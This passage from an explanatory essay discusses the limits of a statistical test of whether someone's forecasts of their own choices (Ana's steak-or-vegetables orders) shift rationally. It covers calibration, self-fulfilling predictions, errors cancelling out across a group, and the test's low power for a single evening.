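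Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If Ana says 0.5 every morning, her movement and the fall in her uncertainty are both 0.25 whatever she orders, so she passes perfectly even if she orders vegetables every night. A separate check comparing her predictions with how often the event happens would reveal the error.

The test applies only to her probabilities, so her desire for steak can change by any amount during the day, as long as she doesn't misjudge what she will order. For example, a diner could long for steak at noon, be disgusted by it at six, and have predicted both.

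Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of one's own choice may also affect the outcome. Many of Read and van Leeuwen's participants felt they ought to take the snack they had first asked for, and the researchers suspected in hindsight that planning to eat fruit had made people somewhat more likely to eat it. If Ana tells us every hour that she will probably have steak, she may order it partly to be consistent, and her forecasts will look more accurate than they would have been if we had left her alone.

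### Groups and single evenings

If a large group fails the test by more than chance could explain, at least some of its members don't forecast as a rational person with accurate starting probabilities would. The test doesn't show which members these are, or whether they started with inaccurate probabilities or revised them badly in response to later events.

Errors can also cancel out across people. Suppose everyone has a 0.3 chance of ordering vegetables. As we have seen, someone who predicts 0.1 shows 0.16 too much movement. Someone who predicts 0.4 shows a movement of 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.22 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.24, which is 0.02 too little movement. A group of ten people who predict 0.1 and eighty who predict 0.4 would therefore pass the test, although all ninety are wrong.

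The test has almost no power when applied to one person on one evening, because the equality holds only on average. Even if Ana is rational and makes a single forecast of 0.3, her movement will be either 0.49 or 0.09, not 0.21. The day in the table with movement of 0.93 is stronger evidence, but not by much. Movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.21, it can reach 0.93 on at most 0.21/0.93, or about 23%, of days. A rational forecaster could therefore have a day like Ana's every week or so, if she happened to get striking news that pointed first one way and then the other.

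The other measurements have the same limitation. If 42% of hungry people choose an unhealthy snack and only 26% of full people do, then hunger changed the choice of about 16 people in a hundred, but we can't tell which of the 42 would have chosen a healthy snack when full. A returned coat may just be the wrong size. To criticise Ana herself, we would need her own record over many evenings, which the test for fault also requires.

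One order of vegetables can refute only a forecast of exactly 0, and the Ana who never thought of persuasion made no such forecast.
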